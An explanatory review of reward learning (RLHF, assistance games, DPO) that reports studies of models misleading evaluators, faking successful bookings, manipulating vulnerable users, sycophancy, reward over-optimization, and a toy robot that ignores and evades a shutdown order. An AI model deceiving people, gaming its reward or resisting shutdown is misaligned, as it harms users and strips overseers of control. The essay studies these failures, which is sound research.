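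To see what RLHF would learn, suppose (with invented numbers) that a working installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the program is worth 0, and installation works half the time. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, and so values such a log at −1.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as the evaluator sees it |
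|---|---|---|
| Skips the second program | 0 | −1 |
| Installs it with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors. The incentive would disappear only if evaluators were at least 80% sure that silence meant failure.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a learned policy that looks better to evaluators than the best policy does and makes them overestimate it more. They also define an opposite failure, overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to stop evaluators from underestimating it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

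They prove that when the same events always produce the same observations, if RLHF selects a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show at least one of these failings. The gap between apparent and true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the best policy, so its gap is larger, which means that its average overestimate is larger, its average underestimate is smaller, or both.

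RLHF could in principle correct for this by modeling what evaluators see and believe. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, and it found the best policy in three. But when an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the evaluator minds the suppression. The method also needs an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs.

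### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces models that mislead people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with higher pay for correct judgments. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program.

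The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This was a reasonable stand-in for their judgments because the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

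RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their output more often. The table shows how much approval changed and how often people accepted wrong output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
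| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges were still taking care after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on programs. The models had learned to invent statistics, pick out misleading quotations and argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

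This is strong evidence that RLHF can make errors harder to detect, because the judges were real people and nobody had told the models to deceive them. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in products, because the models were small, the time limits were strict, and the programming reward was cruder than most reward models.

### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also train on feedback from users, which costs them nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 and used a method related to RLHF that learns from single ratings instead of comparisons.

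In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users rewarded this. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users from clues about their character and behaved normally with the others. An assistance game is also meant to teach a model to infer something hidden about a person from what they say, but this model used that skill to exploit people because it was rewarded for their approval. Annotators are harder to target this way, since the model usually knows nothing about who will judge it.

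Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into the training data, but this did little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. They also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of traveling instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather. The harmful models often showed no problems on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

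The researchers simulated all the users and designed some of them to reward bad behavior. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users would react similarly, which seems plausible for flattery and for lies that users can't immediately check.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

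The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

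This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish results from training with each change left out, so we can't tell how much the user ratings contributed. The account fits the experiments by Williams and colleagues. It also suggests that a reward signal can restrain sycophancy as well as cause it, since OpenAI says its older signal had restrained it. The advance trial and the training both failed because they measured whether people liked the model.

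### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy remains common. Lee's Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) summarizes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March, which covered 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When people described something they had done, other people endorsed it 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again, so their ratings would have rewarded its sycophancy.

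Another Stanford team tracked known weaknesses of language models over time, according to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three grew worse, including sycophancy.

Recent work casts doubt on whether preference training is the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of training. The table averages their results over the three families.

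| Sycophantic behavior | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sharing the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in the last two rows came from supervised fine-tuning.

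*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models and reached a partly different conclusion. Pretrained models already shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more if it came from a professor than from someone unreliable. This is partly sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every model with further training gave way more often. When the user named another answer, most of the further-trained models dropped firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

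The two teams disagree about how pretrained models respond to pressure, perhaps because Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful arguments, while Yao and colleagues used short objections to multiple-choice answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of a statement substantially changes the measured rate in these tests.

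These findings don't rule out RLHF as a cause of sycophancy. The model families that Yang and colleagues tested used DPO or a similar method for preference training, rather than training a policy against a separate reward model. Companies also often have existing models write supervised examples, which can pass sycophancy from one model to another. The findings do show that a developer could stop rewarding approval and still have a sycophantic model.

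### The case for assistance games

The argument that assistance games would avoid these failures has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person truly wants and on what actually happens.
2. Fooling the person changes neither of these, so it does not raise the reward.
3. The assistant does only what raises its expected reward.
4. The assistant therefore has no incentive to deceive the person.

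The first premise is true of the game by definition, but in training, something has to calculate the reward. In the Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a computer compared the house with the blueprint, so persuasion could not change the result. The judge they propose for chatbots could still accept a convincing wrong answer. Hidden tests are harder to fool, though a model can learn to pass them without doing what the user wanted.

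Wen and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that how much a model misleads people depends on the reward. They also trained models on the true reward, based on the right answer to each question or a full set of tests for each program. These models were right more often, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less than the models trained on imitations of human judgment. This supports the argument for assistance games, but the experiment didn't involve one. Each model wrote a single response and had nothing to infer about what anyone wanted. The improvement came from an accurate reward, which developers can also use in the separated approach when they have one.

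The second premise has exceptions. Some people want reassurance for its own sake, so a flattering answer before an exam may give them part of what they want. The premise also assumes that θ, the person's wants, stays fixed, as in the 2016 definition. If the assistant could influence θ and were rewarded for satisfying wants, it could gain by steering people toward wants that are easy to satisfy. Ma and colleagues allow θ to change during a conversation, so their version of the game doesn't rule this out.

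The third premise describes an optimal player, and a trained network may fall well short of one. The network would probably start as a pretrained model that already tends to agree with people. Training would correct this only if agreement sometimes lowered the reward. If the simulated users were never mistaken, for example, agreeing with them would never lower the reward, and the assistant would still have the habit when it met real users.

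### When an optimal assistant hides things

Even an optimal player with the true reward may limit what a person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues study games in which both players see only part of the situation.

Their first example supports the argument for assistance games. An assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 points on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, the person can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, for an average of 0.5 points. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures,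 while RLHF gave the agent in Lang's example a reason to hide them.

Emmons and colleagues then look for cases of observation interference. An action interferes if the assistant could have achieved the same effects while giving the person a more informative view. They find three reasons why an optimal assistant might interfere.

One reason is to pass on what the assistant knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which work with the other software on the machine. If the assistant can't send messages, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person sees fewer versions but is certain to choose one that works.

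The assistant might also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer specializes in graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the processor's brand. Both computers have ordinary processors, so if the assistant described them honestly, the person's choice would reveal only which brand they prefer. The assistant can instead make one look like a graphics machine, see which type the person chooses, and use that information for later jobs.

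The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings, and the better one is equally likely to be ahead by 1 point or 7. A full manual shows the exact gap, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, so a person who reads the summary expects a gap of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more reliably when the gap looks larger, using RLHF's formula for annotators. With the reliability parameter k set to 1, the person earns about 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. An assistant that maximizes only the person's reward would therefore withhold the manual.

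None of these cases makes the person worse off on average, since an optimal assistant interferes only when this increases the reward they share. Emmons and colleagues also prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They therefore call the behavior interference, not deception. When they look at the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions, they find that an optimal pair of policies without interference always exists.

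But real users don't know a neural network's policy, so the person choosing a computer would believe the false description. Many people would call the description a lie even if it led to better service. Filtering a list could also be harmful if the assistant were wrong about which versions were compatible, and helpful and harmful filtering look the same from the outside.

Chatbots have less reason to interfere than the assistants in these examples because they can talk. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can exchange unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even when the person takes everything at face value. The assistant can say which versions work and ask which kind of computer the person prefers. The result assumes the person chooses perfectly, so it doesn't remove the incentive to simplify for people who make mistakes. That incentive seems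 the least worrying, since we expect a good adviser to leave out details that would only confuse us.

### Judging after the consequences

Developers can remove some of the incentive to mislead people without training the model as a player in an assistance game. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators judge advice after seeing what it led to. An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and the model can get a higher rating by making the evaluator too optimistic.

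Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulate them. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about products, decides what to buy and then learns whether the product has the features they needed. A language model standing in for the customer compares the chatbots' service only after this step. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so false claims can't improve it. Developers can use these comparisons in ordinary RLHF or DPO.

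Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with 200 people, who had to choose products that met particular requirements. Participants earned 1 point for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, and 0 for buying nothing. They lost 1 point for buying an unsuitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
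|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True reward | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were at first almost equally happy with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the one trained with hindsight, so the usual ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. Those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Effects outside shopping were smaller. On a separate test where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

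In these shopping tasks, hindsight provides much of the honesty expected from an assistance game, because the evaluator's reward now depends on whether the customer got what they needed. Hindsight could also have caught the false bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, since the traveler would eventually find no ticket. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

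Hindsight helps only with consequences that the evaluator sees. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. An assistant that talked them out of a good purchase could therefore keep its high rating, much like the assistant that discouraged travelers from booking. Many consequences of advice about health, careers or relationships take years to appear or are hard to trace to one conversation, and a simulator may get them wrong. The reward in an assistance game would count these consequences by definition, but developers trying to train an assistant this way would also have to estimate them.

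## Over-optimization and mistaken models of the person

Showing evaluators the consequences can make their judgments more accurate, but a reward model trained on those judgments is still an estimate from limited data. RLHF holds this estimate fixed while it optimizes the policy, so the policy can learn to exploit the estimate's errors. An assistant that remained uncertain about the reward could ask or hold back instead, if it was uncertain about the right things.

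### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of over-optimization. Because human labels would have been too expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the annotators. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimized policies against them, and scored the results with the gold model. The policies came from the GPT-3 family and are now only of historical interest, but later experiments found curves of the same shape.

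At first both scores rise. Then the smaller model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at about 0.74 when d is 7.4 and returns to its starting value when d reaches 20. For best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, the formula is d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

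Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, although a larger policy might have been expected to find more errors to exploit.

Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in the score is real, but quality still goes up. For quality to fall, a higher score has to stop predicting higher quality. For instance, longer answers may be better among those the annotators compared, but the policy may then write answers far longer than any of those. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind cause most of the decline.

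Real annotators can also prefer the wrong answer, a source of error their experiment leaves out because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. Over-optimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods such as DPO.

### Acting on a belief about rewards

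Suppose an assistant has to free up space on a writer's laptop. It estimates an 80% chance that the old drafts are clutter and a 20% chance that the writer treasures them. The table gives invented rewards for two actions.

| Action | If the drafts are clutter | If the writer treasures them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete drafts and temporary files | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Delete only temporary files | 3 | 3 | 3 |

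An assistant that maximizes average reward and expects to learn nothing more will delete everything, including the drafts. By Theorem 2 of the 2016 assistance-game paper, its best action depends only on the average reward, so being uncertain doesn't make it cautious. Choosing by the worst case alone would spare the drafts, but that is a different objective.

Now suppose the assistant can ask about the drafts, which subtracts 1 point. It can delete the temporary files, ask, and delete the drafts only if the writer agrees. That earns 9 points if the drafts are clutter and 2 if they aren't, for an average of 7.6. The same maximizer now waits before deleting the drafts, the one action that the two reward functions score differently, because deleting them first would make the answer useless. It asks unless it is already more than about 95.7% sure that the drafts are clutter.

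The same reasoning can give an assistant a motive to accept correction. Suppose it can announce that it is about to delete everything and give the writer a chance to stop it, and that being stopped would earn 0. If the writer always decides correctly, waiting is worth 8 points on average, compared with 4 for going ahead. If the writer decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the assistant should wait only if e is below one third. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot gains by letting a person switch it off if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is reasonably rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief and any pattern of human error.

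### Confidence in the wrong answer

In these examples, the assistant's probabilities were accurate. Suppose instead that its model of the person is wrong about how often writers open their old drafts. It assumes that people who consider the drafts clutter leave them unopened in 90% of weeks, and that people who treasure them do so in only 50%. Each week the drafts go unopened then multiplies the odds that they are clutter by 1.8. Starting from 80%, the assistant is 95.9% sure they are clutter after three such weeks, so it deletes them without asking.

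If people who treasure their drafts leave them unopened just as often, the assistant should still be only 80% confident and should still ask. More observation makes the mistake worse, since the assistant would be 99.9% confident after ten weeks of unopened drafts.

An assistant can't learn both the reward function and the human model from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function can explain any behavior. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want coffee and choose well, hate it and always choose badly, or want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so watching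 more mornings wouldn't help the assistant choose between them.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the program, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite and always acts against those wants is about as simple as the true one. They also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is more complex than some absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, thinking of an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.

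The assistant therefore needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The problem isn't hopeless, because people often agree about each other's motives and so must already share some of these assumptions.

In comments on his *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Stuart Armstrong gave the example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. An assistant that assumed people were always rational would conclude that this person liked being threatened. Paul Christiano argued that this mistake wouldn't lead the assistant to threaten people. If it treats their wants as fixed and their words as reliable, it doesn't expect a threat to change what they say. On this view, an assistant with a wrong model of people is more likely to misread them than to manipulate them.

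### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that some models tolerate more error than others. A model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates none. A model that assumes people choose better options more often, as RLHF does, can still identify the best policies if people's most likely action is in fact the best one. But none of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if they are wrong about the discount factor γ or about how actions change the world.

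*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then showed that even a tiny mistake about the discount factor γ can lead to a very different reward function. For example, a reward function might add 90 points when someone enters a room and subtract 100 when they leave one step later. If γ is 0.9, the later penalty is discounted to 90 and the two cancel, so an assistant that assumes this value can add the pair a million times over and still explain the person's behavior perfectly. If the true γ is 0.91, each pair is worth −1, and together they outweigh everything the person cares about.

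This is a worst case, and a sensible prior would give very little weight to a reward function with a million such pairs. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these failures. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too show that a small bias can cause a large error, but only by placing the bias on exactly the actions the assistant observed. They then assume, roughly, that raising a reward parameter never makes an action less likely and then more likely again. Under this assumption, which they consider reasonable, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between people's real behavior and the model's predictions. In their experiments,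 which included a lunar landing game with data from real players, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' bound assumes only one reward function best fits the data. They also object that two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues give a good reason to keep improving models of human behavior, but we can't use their bound to judge when a model is good enough to trust with an irreversible decision.

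Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that mistaking the type of a person's irrationality makes it harder to infer what they want than the irrationality itself does. A person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk past a large reward without noticing it, and an assistant that assumes they plan further ahead will infer that they don't want it. RLHF avoids some of these problems, because learning from an annotator's comparison of two finished responses requires no assumption about how far ahead the annotator plans.

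### The dispute over deference

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens to the off switch when the assistant's reward function contains a mistake. In the paper's games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 points if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the assistant assigns the risky action 54 points when θ is 1.

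The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it expects at least 2 points for continuing and 0 for stopping. The disaster happens 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 points from the average, more than the person can make up with any strategy. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey the order, the person could average 0.9 points. But when he also gave the faulty robot a way around the place where it could receive the order, it went that way.

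The theorems about deference don't apply to this robot, because they assume it has the right belief about θ and the right reward function for each value of θ. A defender of assistance games could reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about the sign, and could then have treated the order as evidence of an error. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all of it is intractable.

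Even if the assistant's model of the person is correct, its deference may be temporary. If the writer with the laptop makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the assistant does better to delete everything without waiting once it is more than 97.4% sure that the drafts are clutter. Critics object that an assistant stops deferring once it has learned enough, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

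Shah thinks this is acceptable if the assistant's model of the person is right, because it will then override people only when that serves them. He compares the assistant to parents who are completely devoted to their toddler's interests but wouldn't grant its angry wish that they were dead. He concedes that small errors in the model may leave assistance games with narrow safety margins, and agrees that being unable to switch the assistant off narrows them further. If this were the only objection, he would still want much of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with wider margins.

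Shah's reply works for an ideal assistant, but people want an off switch mainly in case the assistant isn't ideal. Carey's example therefore seems more relevant to engineering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports a similar view. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every problem of a broad class, including problems where the agent can tamper with its reward. It proposes separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task.

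### Partial measures in RLHF

RLHF can't get new feedback from annotators while it optimizes against a frozen reward model, but engineers can limit the damage from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

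Engineers can also train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five, with a larger model as the gold standard. They tried two scoring rules, the lowest of the five scores and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both prevented over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. PPO also required a drift penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

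A group of reward models is a crude version of a belief over rewards, and it fails when all its members make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues made the members more varied by pretraining five networks from scratch with different random seeds. In one summarization test, policies using this group beat the original model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a group whose members shared the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

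But the reward models in the group still shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, and after the policy was trained against the group, about half of its answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in such groups tend to disagree about close cases like those in their training data, but can all make the same error on responses very unlike that data. An assistant would most need to detect its own uncertainty on those unfamiliar responses.

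More recent proposals have the same difficulty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends a reward model that predicts a probability distribution over scores, so that training can give less weight to uncertain scores. This helps only if the distribution widens for unfamiliar responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment in which using disagreement within a group of reward models to choose what to label next worked no better than choosing at random.

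New labels on the latest policy's responses provide information that no combination of existing reward models can. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on these labels. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than with one round. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 8, one round gives a score of 0.74 and four rounds give 1.85, because each round stays on the steep early part of the curve. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers didn't test.

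### Which errors uncertainty would reduce

Uncertainty about the reward is most useful when the assistant has too little evidence and can get more. An assistant with an accurate belief about the reward would then ask before doing anything irreversible. In RLHF, new labels provide some of this benefit, but engineers decide when to collect them, and the policy can't request one halfway through a task.

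Uncertainty about the reward function can't correct a consistent mistake in how the assistant interprets people. When people prefer answers with broken links, a player in an assistance game can avoid being misled only if its human model allows for people not checking the links. The designer would have to know that people make this mistake, or at least include it among the possibilities. Otherwise, further evidence would make the assistant more confident in the wrong reward function and less willing to let anyone correct it.

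## Direct preference optimization

In RLHF, the reward model is a separate network, and the policy can exploit its errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) introduced a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using a single loss and no reinforcement learning. With direct preference optimization (DPO), one network learns both what people prefer and how to respond, which looks like a step toward an assistance game.

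### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the KL-penalized objective of RLHF. For a single prompt x, the policy π should maximize

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))]

where the average is over the policy's own responses y. Dividing by −β turns this into minimizing

E[log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

To combine the two terms, we define a new policy:

π\*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

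This is the reference policy with high-reward responses made more likely. Z(x) is the sum of πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimize is now

E[log(π(y|x)/π\*(y|x))] − log Z(x)

The first term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The second term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π\*.

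Researchers already knew this formula, but Z(x) made it hard to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward, by taking logarithms and rearranging:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards include the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

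P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π\*(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(π\*(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)))

The last step is to put the network we are training, π, in place of π\* and choose its weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)))

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)), called the implicit reward, as the reward. Dropping Z(x) loses nothing, because comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't determine where zero is on the reward scale. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if πref gives every response some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

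### One comparison

Suppose β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and partway through training the log-ratio log(π/πref) is +2 for the response an annotator preferred and −1 for the one they rejected. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the first response, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the second. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.3), about 57%, and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference were identical, the probability was 50% and the loss was about 0.69.

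The next update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, here 43%. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

For the predicted preference to reach 90%, the gap between the log-ratios has to grow from 3 to about 22. The relative odds of the two responses then differ from the reference policy's by a factor of more than 3 billion. But a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if each response has 100 tokens, each token's probability has to differ from the reference policy's by only about 11% on average.

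DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, which needs extra networks and has to generate new responses throughout training. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO also did at least as well. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

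### Whether this is closer to an assistance game

DPO arguably resembles an assistance game because one network both represents people's preferences and generates the responses, just as a single policy does both jobs in an assistance game. DPO therefore has no step like the one that caused the baking robot's trouble, where one module passed a finished estimate to another.

The counterargument is that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF. In the two-phase game that matches an idealized version of RLHF, engineers use policy optimization only to calculate the assistant's best response. DPO shortens that calculation without changing the game. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if optimization is exact and the reward model and policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

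A player in an assistance game plans for what it will learn while it works, whereas DPO combines learning and acting only within training. DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy can't choose actions that would tell it more about what someone wants. It produces one implicit reward function and assigns no probabilities to other possible reward functions. After deployment, as with RLHF, the user's replies don't change the weights.

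DPO has the same difficulty with disagreement among annotators. In the college admissions example, a chatbot trained with DPO would also learn to leave out the Pell Grant.

DPO could come closer to an assistance game if the raters comparing responses judged a clarifying question by the answer it led to. But a reward model could learn from the same comparisons, so the advantage would come from the data, not from DPO.

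### Responses that nobody compared

Although the two methods have the same ideal solution, they can behave differently when the comparisons cover only some of the possible responses. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses. The reference policy assigns the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes it. RLHF would never produce this policy, because its penalty for drifting from the reference policy rules out any response that the reference policy never gives.

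The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. If the reference gave the third response a probability of 0.002, the odd policy would correspond to a reward function that scores the third response about 0.77 points above the first. RLHF would produce the same policy if its reward model had that error. The practical question is therefore which method is more likely to make such errors. DPO has a particular risk because probabilities must add up to 1. When training makes a rejected response less likely, something else has to become more likely, and it may be a response that no annotator has seen.

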